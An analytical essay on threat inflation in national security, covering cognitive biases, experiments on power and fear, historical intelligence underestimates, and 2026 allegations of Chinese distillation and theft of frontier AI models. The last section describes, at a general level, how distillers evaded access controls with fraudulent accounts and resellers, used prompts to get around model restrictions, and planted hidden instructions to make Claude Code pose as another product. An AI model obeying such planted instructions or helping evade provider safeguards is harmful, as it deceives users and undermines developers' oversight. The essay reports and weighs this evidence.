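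Kahneman and Renshon see this error in Israeli arguments against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Keeping the Sinai would help Israel in a war, but returning it could make war less likely. Suppose Israel had a 10 per cent chance of losing a war if it kept the Sinai and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. If returning the territory reduced the chance of war from 50 to 10 per cent, the overall chance of defeat would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. Someone who considered only the chance of losing once a war began would still want to keep the Sinai.

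**Reactive devaluation** means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

The other three biases make people more willing to fight, but do not necessarily make the enemy look more dangerous:

- **Loss aversion** makes people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In one experiment, people who owned a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. If two countries each give up a tenth of their weapons, both may therefore feel cheated.
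- **Risk-seeking in losses** makes people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. Leaders who are losing a war may keep fighting for the same reason.
- **Positive illusions** make people too confident in their own abilities and prospects. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution.

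Overconfidence can even make a threat look too small, because a leader who expects to win easily has probably underestimated the enemy. McDermott (2026) gives a similar example. As fewer people remember the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leaders may fear nuclear war too little and become more willing to take risks.

Most of the experiments Kahneman and Renshon rely on were not about conflict, and they do not claim that a bias can explain any particular decision. While listing biases, they noticed that the biases favored hawks, but they "found no deep reason" for the pattern.

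### Believing what a policy requires

The biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list can affect anyone, including people with nothing to gain. Thrall and Cramer, drawing on Robert Jervis, contrast such mental shortcuts with motivated biases, which help people protect their self-image or justify decisions they have already made. For example, after President Bush told Americans that Iraq was the central front in the war on terror, he would have found it painful to conclude that the war was unnecessary, whatever the evidence.

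On this view, leaders may choose a policy first and then come to believe whatever makes it seem right. This makes interest and belief harder to separate. An official whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to believe in it and may never need to lie. Leaders who look self-serving to others can sincerely think they are acting for the country.

### Whether power makes people more fearful

Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, argues that stronger countries feel less safe, whereas most theories of international politics assume they feel safer. People who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feeling, which tends to make them more suspicious.

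In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Pomeroy randomly assigned some to lead a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its nuclear sites. The others led a country of similar strength, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying them. People in the powerful group rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for an attack was higher by about the same amount. The effect was stronger among those who already thought other countries were often hostile to China.

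A larger experiment in May 2024, with 1,434 American adults, added a group assigned to lead a weaker country whose strike had a 5 per cent chance of success. People leading the powerful country agreed more strongly than this group that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They also felt more urgency and more confidence in their own judgment, and their support for an attack was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

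Support for an attack rose the most, but this is the weakest evidence of bias, because attacking makes more sense when it is likely to work. The belief that the neighbour was more hostile is harder to justify, because the chance that it would attack was the same for everyone.

Pomeroy attributes most of these effects to intuitive thinking. But one of the three questions used to measure it asked whether risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Someone who had just read that an attack had a 90 per cent chance of success might say yes after careful thought. Some people may also have shown motivated bias, deciding that an attack would work and then persuading themselves that the neighbour deserved it.

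Other studies disagree about the effect of power. Pomeroy cites an experiment by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero in which people in the stronger position felt less threatened.

Pomeroy tested whether the pattern held among people with real influence by reanalysing a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Of these, 105 worked in foreign policy, the security services or related posts, and the rest included journalists, academics and business people. Those who thought Russia had become stronger and more influential were more likely to see the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine as threats. Each one-unit rise in Pomeroy's measure of perceived Russian power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat, and with a 0.18-point increase on the five-point threat scales for both NATO expansion and Ukraine. The three analyses included between 207 and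 222 people.

Pomeroy controlled for ruling-party membership, military service and general attitudes to the use of force, but the result is still a correlation. Russians who trusted official statements may have heard both that their country was strong again and that enemies surrounded it. In a separate experiment, though, Americans who read that their country's power had grown over the past decade saw more threats than those who read that it had declined.

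Pomeroy also used a computer model to analyse 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, about 142 million words. The model places words close together if they tend to appear near the same words. Words linking the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong with threats and hostility were closer to terms for American strength, such as "strong" and "capable", than to terms for weakness. For example, a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy described the Soviet Union as militarily inferior in almost all circumstances, then listed its growing submarine, missile defence and space programmes.

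This is suggestive, but officials often compare "our capability" with "the Soviet threat" in the same paragraph, regardless of how they feel. Terms for strength were also closer to words such as "feel" and "instinct", but the correlation was only 0.048.

Pomeroy uses "inflation" to mean more fear than standard theories predict, not more than the evidence supports, so these studies do not show that powerful people exaggerate threats and weaker people judge them correctly. Still, the volunteers had no defence budget to protect, so the experiments suggest that people can become more fearful even when they have nothing to gain from it. The effects on their judgments of the threat were small, about a quarter of a point, and could not alone explain an error as large as the missile gap.

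### Telling the explanations apart

Thrall and Cramer add two other explanations, one realist and one constructivist. Realists argue that uncertainty makes high estimates rational, especially after a surprise attack. Some also excuse leaders who exaggerate to prepare the public for a real danger. Constructivists argue that a nation's identity, history and values determine whom it sees as a threat. Americans worry about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's, though Britain has more. According to the Cato Institute's *Delusions of Danger*, many Americans hold two beliefs of this sort so deeply that new information hardly affects them: that the world is very dangerous, and that American power is the main thing keeping it peaceful.

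The four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Fear falls as information improves | Fear grows while uncertainty shrinks |
| Domestic politics | Leaders sound more worried in public than in private, and claims follow budgets and elections | Private papers are as alarmed as public speeches |
| Psychological | Leaders are sincerely afraid, and people with nothing to gain make the same mistakes | Leaders privately understand how they look to the rival |
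| Constructivist | The same weapons cause more fear in some countries' hands than in others' | Fear depends only on the weapons |

Cramer (2002), in *National security panics*, tested three of these explanations on American fears of the Soviet Union that peaked in 1950, 1960 and 1980. She found from leaders' private discussions that they knew their own actions could provoke Moscow, which the fundamental attribution error would not predict. She concluded that domestic politics best explained all three cases. Militarism was a main cause each time, along with leaders who oversold the threat in 1950 and elections in 1960 and 1980.

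Cramer argues that uncertainty cannot explain the panic of 1960, because uncertainty peaked just after Sputnik in 1957 and had fallen sharply by 1960, while public fear kept growing. This is a good test of the realist explanation, but she may overstate how much uncertainty had fallen. In August 1960 the intelligence agencies still could not agree on a single forecast. Her evidence from private discussions is stronger, although it shows what leaders thought, not why the public believed them. She also accepts that leaders can later come to believe exaggerated claims through blowback, so later private papers might look sincere even if the claims began as a political tactic.

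These motives can be hard to separate in the case of Iraq. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), scholars still disagreed about the reasons for the invasion twenty years later. Some, including Melvyn Leffler, think the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect Americans from another attack. Others, including Ahsan Butt, think it used the September 11 attacks and the supposed weapons to pursue American dominance. The administration could have both feared another attack and wanted dominance.

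### When an interested speaker is right

If someone gains from a claim, that is a good reason to check it carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. Kahneman and Renshon likewise say that a biased judgment can be correct. In the 1930s many European politicians explained Hitler's behaviour as a reaction to the harsh peace that followed the First World War. A hawk who simply assumed that Hitler was aggressive by nature would have been right, even though he might have been reasoning badly.

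People who stand to gain from a threat are often the only ones who know much about it. Few organisations outside governments can afford to track foreign missiles, so anyone who ignored all interested sources would have little evidence. This applies both to an air force that reports new enemy bombers and to an AI company that reports the theft of its models.

Friedman's chapter, published by a libertarian institute, ends by recommending limits on military spending and on presidents' power to wage war. By his own reasoning, an analyst who wants a smaller military has a motive to see fewer threats. But readers can check whether the three services receive similar shares of the budget each year. A claim is also more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, an air force that admits its rival has fewer bombers than previously thought gives up an argument for buying more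 of its own.

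## When threats were estimated too low

Most research on threat inflation examines a few famous exaggerations, above all Iraq. Researchers can learn from these cases how a warning went wrong, but not how often that happens. In her 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps cautioned that generalising from Iraq alone may lead people to expect more threat inflation than there is.

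### What the famous cases leave out

Suppose a government considered 100 possible dangers over several decades and warned the public about 40 of them.

| | Threat was real | Threat was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | 30 | 10 |
| No warning | 6 | 54 |

A quarter of this government's warnings were false. Historians will write about the ten false alarms and perhaps the six surprises, but few will write about the 30 sound warnings. Suppose another government gave only twelve warnings, ten of them false. Historians would have the same number of false alarms to write about, although five-sixths of this second government's warnings were false. Nobody could tell the two governments apart without counting the sound warnings.

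Miller (2021) did this kind of counting in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* for secret American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. He found 199 testable judgments from 1957 to 1966. This table is calculated from the percentages in his online appendix.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies predicted a move towards nuclear weapons | 57 | 26 |
| Agencies predicted none | 17 | 99 |

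About 31 per cent of the warnings were wrong, but the rate fell sharply, from 18 of 32 in 1957 and 1958 to 8 of 51 from 1960 to 1966. Someone who studied only the first two years would have concluded that most such warnings were wrong.

The 199 judgments are not independent, because the agencies assessed West Germany and Japan 20 times each. Miller also had to leave out 54 judgments that used words like "might" and so could never be wrong. Some of the 99 correct reassurances were easy, since few people expected a Danish or Albanian bomb. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that audiences always asked him for the agencies' score and that he usually gave a vague answer, partly because so many of the agencies' judgments had been too easy.

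Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and reported in Good Authority in 2018 that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. Miller's figures for 1960 to 1966 also show more underestimates than overestimates, but by a much smaller margin, with 13 missed moves and 8 false warnings. The two scholars counted different things, since Miller tested predictions of what countries intended and Bollfrass also looked at how far their programmes had got.

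Both counts cover overestimates, not threat inflation. To find how often officials inflated threats, someone would have to compare a representative set of their public warnings with what they knew at the time.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became more precise and less accurate as analysts worked on it. In October 1946, with very little evidence, they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted it could come before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to the president in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date.

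CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test, according to the National Security Archive. American aircraft had already collected fallout from the test. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, and that Truman thought they would never succeed.

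The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviets could get. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining poorer deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

A chemical engineer in eastern Germany gave the CIA a chance to correct its estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. From December 1946 he reported that his factory was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and sending it to the Soviet Union. The shipments soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much pure calcium. It was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the geological surveys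 and concluded that the Soviets could not have that much ore. In June 1947 even their deliberate worst case, which assumed that Soviet scientists would progress as fast as the Americans had, put the first Soviet bomb test in January 1950. The test took place four months earlier.

The Soviets also had stolen details of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies. Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet secret police chief who ran the project, telephoned a witness straight after the test to ask, "Did it look like the American one?", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, accept that the theft partly explains why the test came early. The historian David Holloway thinks that without it the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. If he is right,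 espionage explains more than half of the CIA's four-year error, and the analysts' other mistakes explain the rest.

The CIA's analysts had considered espionage and dismissed it. Steury found that in July 1950, five months after British police arrested Fuchs, they still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

The failure also had organisational causes. In a book that Jackson summarises in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton points out that Groves had controlled all nuclear intelligence on Germany during the war, whereas several agencies shared the work on the Soviet Union. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. It spent more time on whether Moscow was about to start a war, and correctly judged this unlikely, even though it underestimated Soviet nuclear capability.

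### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After overestimating Soviet long-range missiles during the missile gap, the American agencies underestimated them for most of the next decade. Garthoff gives their forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
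| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles for the current year and the next one or two were mostly accurate, because satellites could photograph launch sites under construction. To look further ahead, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed that Moscow would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, and in 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that it would not try to match the American total. Even Air Force intelligence, whose 1960 forecast had been hundreds of missiles too high, was too low when it forecast 600 to 900 for mid-1970.

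The agencies overestimated some Soviet weapons and underestimated others at the same time. In February 1960, when they were forecasting far too many intercontinental missiles, they also expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles. The Soviets built 709. The agencies had made a similar mistake about medium bombers, expecting about 700 when the true number was more than twice that. Garthoff explains that American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners did too. But Soviet planners had American and allied nuclear forces close to their borders.

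### Iraq before 1991

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used huge electromagnets called calutrons. American scientists had used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts thought to look for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq regularly but visited only the sites Iraq had declared.

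When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. The US Air Force's survey of the war reports that inspectors later found more than twenty. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, recalled analysts telling him before the war that Saddam Hussein was five to ten years from a bomb.

Cheney added that Iraq had been "perhaps within a year" of a nuclear weapon, which is at the alarming end of later estimates. By the time of the war, Iraq had enriched only about a kilogram of uranium, none of it to weapons grade, and its emergency plan to make a single bomb from reactor fuel was far from finished. It is therefore much clearer that the agencies misjudged the size of the programme than that they misjudged when Iraq could have built a bomb.

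### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found this believable.

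In the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But Western governments did not understand how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued after the treaty. The size of the Western error is hard to quantify because there was no equivalent of a missile forecast.

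Biological weapons are easier to hide than missiles. A satellite photograph of a fermentation plant cannot show whether it makes vaccine or anthrax. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they had little military value, and this made it easier to assume that Soviet leaders agreed.

While the United States was underestimating this programme, it was also making another accusation on much weaker evidence. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins in South-East Asia, where refugees described a "yellow rain". The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that the yellow spots collected as evidence were mostly bee droppings.

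### How one error prepares the next

The first overcorrection came within a year of the Soviet test. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States. Garthoff writes that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

The missile gap may likewise have encouraged the low forecasts that followed it, since analysts who had just embarrassed themselves by predicting hundreds of missiles had good reason not to do it again. But Garthoff does not make this connection, and the analysts' belief that Moscow wanted only a deterrent could have produced the low numbers by itself. He does say that the low forecasts made the real Soviet build-up more alarming when it came, which led to what he calls "the second missile gap", the fear that American missile silos had become vulnerable. Albert Wohlstetter's complaint about the same forecasts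 helped bring about Team B.

Iraq is the clearest case. In an August 2002 speech, Cheney warned that Hussein would have nuclear weapons "fairly soon" and argued that reassuring intelligence should be distrusted because analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that the analysts, shaken by this mistake, were determined not to be fooled again.

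This was partly reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has a nuclear programme, and that inspectors would miss one 20 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a programme falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17 per cent. An analyst who has learned from 1991 that inspectors miss 80 per cent of programmes would lower it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent. But the analysts applied this lesson to the much better inspections of 2002, when inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, a right their predecessors before the Gulf War lacked.

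A few swings from low to high do not prove that each error caused the next. Even if the direction of every error were random, about half of them would differ from the one before. Errors also do not always alternate. The missile gap followed the bomber gap, and both estimates were too high. Miller's figures show that analysts can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Between the late 1950s and the 1960s, false warnings fell from 42 to 5 per cent of all judgments, while missed moves stayed at 8 or 9 per cent. Miller credits the improvement to learning. Spy satellites do not explain it well, because the estimates improved most for American allies such as West Germany and Japan, which the satellites were not targeting.

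### What scholars can answer

Kreps treats the heavy attention to Iraq as a trade-off between depth and breadth, and calls Thrall and Cramer's book a good first step toward comparing more cases. Scholars such as Miller and Bollfrass have added some of that breadth by counting successes as well as failures.

Experiments also avoid the problem, because researchers do not choose the participants for having made a famous mistake. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman asked some national security officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent on average, and exceeded 100 per cent on 244. Officials tended to overestimate the chance that the statement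 they were judging was true, and Friedman suggests that this helps explain threat inflation.

The same bias should make officials too ready to believe reassuring claims, such as that a country has stopped its weapons programme. It would produce mostly false alarms only if a government asked mostly about dangers. The officials were also giving quick answers to a survey. When other researchers checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their normal work, they found that the analysts had been underconfident.

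Detailed case studies can still show how a particular claim came to be exaggerated. Anyone can compare the 2002 white paper on Iraq with the secret estimate behind it and see which doubts officials removed. That finding does not depend on whether other American warnings were accurate.

It is harder to use such cases to judge a new warning. Suppose that officials release evidence selectively in 80 per cent of inflated warnings and 70 per cent of sound ones. A reader who starts with an even chance that a warning is inflated, and then notices selective release, should raise that probability only to 53 per cent. If officials do so in 20 per cent of sound warnings instead, the reader should raise it to 80 per cent. Books about exaggerated threats can help readers estimate how often officials release evidence selectively in inflated warnings, but contain little evidence about how often they do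 so in sound ones. This problem affects Kaufmann's four tests less because they compare a claim directly with the evidence for it.

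## What is claimed about theft of frontier AI, and what evidence is public

Throughout 2026, American officials and AI companies have warned that Chinese firms are stealing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence, but a court has tested some of it, and the companies and the government have described other parts.

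Claims of AI "theft" refer to three different acts. An intruder may copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An employee may take trade secrets about how a company designs its chips or trains its models. A competitor may use distillation, which means sending questions to another company's model and training its own on the answers. The competitor can do this without access to the weights, using only an account that it may have paid for while hiding its identity.

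### Copied weights

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that a model's weights are the most attractive target for a thief because copying them provides the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can then modify the model freely.

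She estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would be hard but possible to smuggle out. At one gigabit per second, three terabytes would take just under seven hours to transfer. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading AI developers, so file size alone would not stop a thief.

As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's model weights. Toner's April list of secrets already stolen from top firms includes the Mercor data, Google's chip designs and details of OpenAI's technology that a hacker took from its internal messaging system in 2023, but no weights. The main accusations since then have been about distillation. The closest public case is a 2023 leak, in which somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online. Meta had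 been giving the model to approved researchers.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice may keep quiet. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI a year later, from the *New York Times*. Toner also cites a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found many ways AI companies could improve their security immediately. None of this shows that a theft has taken place, and the public evidence is not yet enough to support a claim that China has stolen the weights of a leading model.

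### The Linwei Ding case

The best-tested evidence of any theft comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

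The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. A company with these documents could train its own models more efficiently if it could also get the chips made, but it would not have a copy of Gemini.

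In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official said after the verdict that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations.

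In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

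The seven theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Amy Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The government has continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

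The acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but it does not prove that the government had no part in the theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a business in China is not the same as the Chinese state. The Justice Department's account describes what Ding planned to build but mentions no working supercomputer.

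One conviction cannot show how common such thefts are. Toner notes that the most valuable secrets about training a model may fit into a sentence or two, and that researchers often carry them in their heads when they change employers. Much of this transfer would leave no files for a prosecutor to find, and some of it is a normal result of experienced people changing jobs.

### What the companies disclosed about distillation

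Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google uses it to make its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and academics use it in research. American companies object when a competitor uses it against their wishes. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids customers to train rival models on Claude's answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The developer can ask the stronger model to write training examples, to spell out its reasoning step by step, or to remove errors from a dataset. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, then train the weaker model to do more of whatever scored well. Toner stresses that none of these methods can "steal" a model wholesale.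 They let a developer speed up or skip parts of training.

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published accusations. The most detailed was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank.

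| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, using tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic explained how it identified the first three companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests. Similar data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The prompts were also unlike normal use, with tens of thousands of variations on one request arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

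This evidence is specific, and Anthropic would look foolish if one of the companies could disprove it. But Anthropic described its records without publishing them. SCSP warns that the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

The totals also depend on how Anthropic separated distillation from other use. The companies reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The US government says that MiniMax's programmers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and check their own software. That would break Anthropic's rules too, but it is not distillation, and the published totals do not show whether it was counted.

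OpenAI's disclosure about DeepSeek supports Anthropic's. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name the company behind it. A mistake about DeepSeek is less likely because OpenAI and Anthropic have separate records and both accuse it, although both compete with it.

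### The White House memo

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used proxy accounts to evade detection and prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

Journalists made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described companies based in China as "China-backed actors", which implies state support. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreigners were "cracking into" American networks to extract the models, which sounds like a theft of weights. It did report Kratsios's statement that the copies cannot match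 the full capabilities of the originals.

Congress also uses the word "theft". The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Whether the campaigns are theft in law is less settled. Toner describes what the companies reported in February as a breach of contract, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls it a novel question whether a model's collected answers can be trade secrets. It suggests that laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the distillers used false credentials.

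### The joint advisory of September 2026

The government made its fullest public accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. A token is a word or part of a word.

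The agencies list the American models that each company used and the skills it was after. They say the companies hid their activity by using resellers known as "transfer stations" to conceal where requests came from, software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers. They also report that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code act as a MiniMax product. A security team can use these details to look for the same patterns in its own records.

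Two of the advisory's most important claims have much less support. One is that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say this at the start of the document and again at the start of their case against the companies, both times without saying how they know. The claim is also modest, because a government can be aware of something without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. Chinese officials could have become aware by reading Anthropic's announcement in February. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by political leaders in Beijing.

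The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale measures how hard the companies tried, not how much of their progress came from distillation.

The agencies may have better evidence that they have kept secret, such as intercepted messages in which Chinese engineers discuss their training data. They wrote the advisory to help companies detect distillation, and they would have had good reason to leave out anything that exposed a source. The claim may therefore be right, but the public cannot check it.

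The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek distilled. In the report they cite, DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that DeepSeek spent more than that to develop the model, but DeepSeek had not claimed otherwise.

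### A check on the dates

Outsiders can check one part of the advisory against public records. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". R1 was the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, and it was built on V3, a general model. A developer cannot ordinarily distil a model before its release, so the American models should have been released before R1 and V3.

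Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* gives the release dates of R1 and its first revision. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) gives the release dates of the OpenAI models, and the research group Epoch AI gives the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
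| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini and nano | |
| May 2025 | | R1-0528, a revised R1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The list refers to "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI has no models with those names. The agencies probably meant the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-4.1.

Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" version were available when R1 came out, so DeepSeek could not have used the others to train the original R1 or V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it by "mid-2025".

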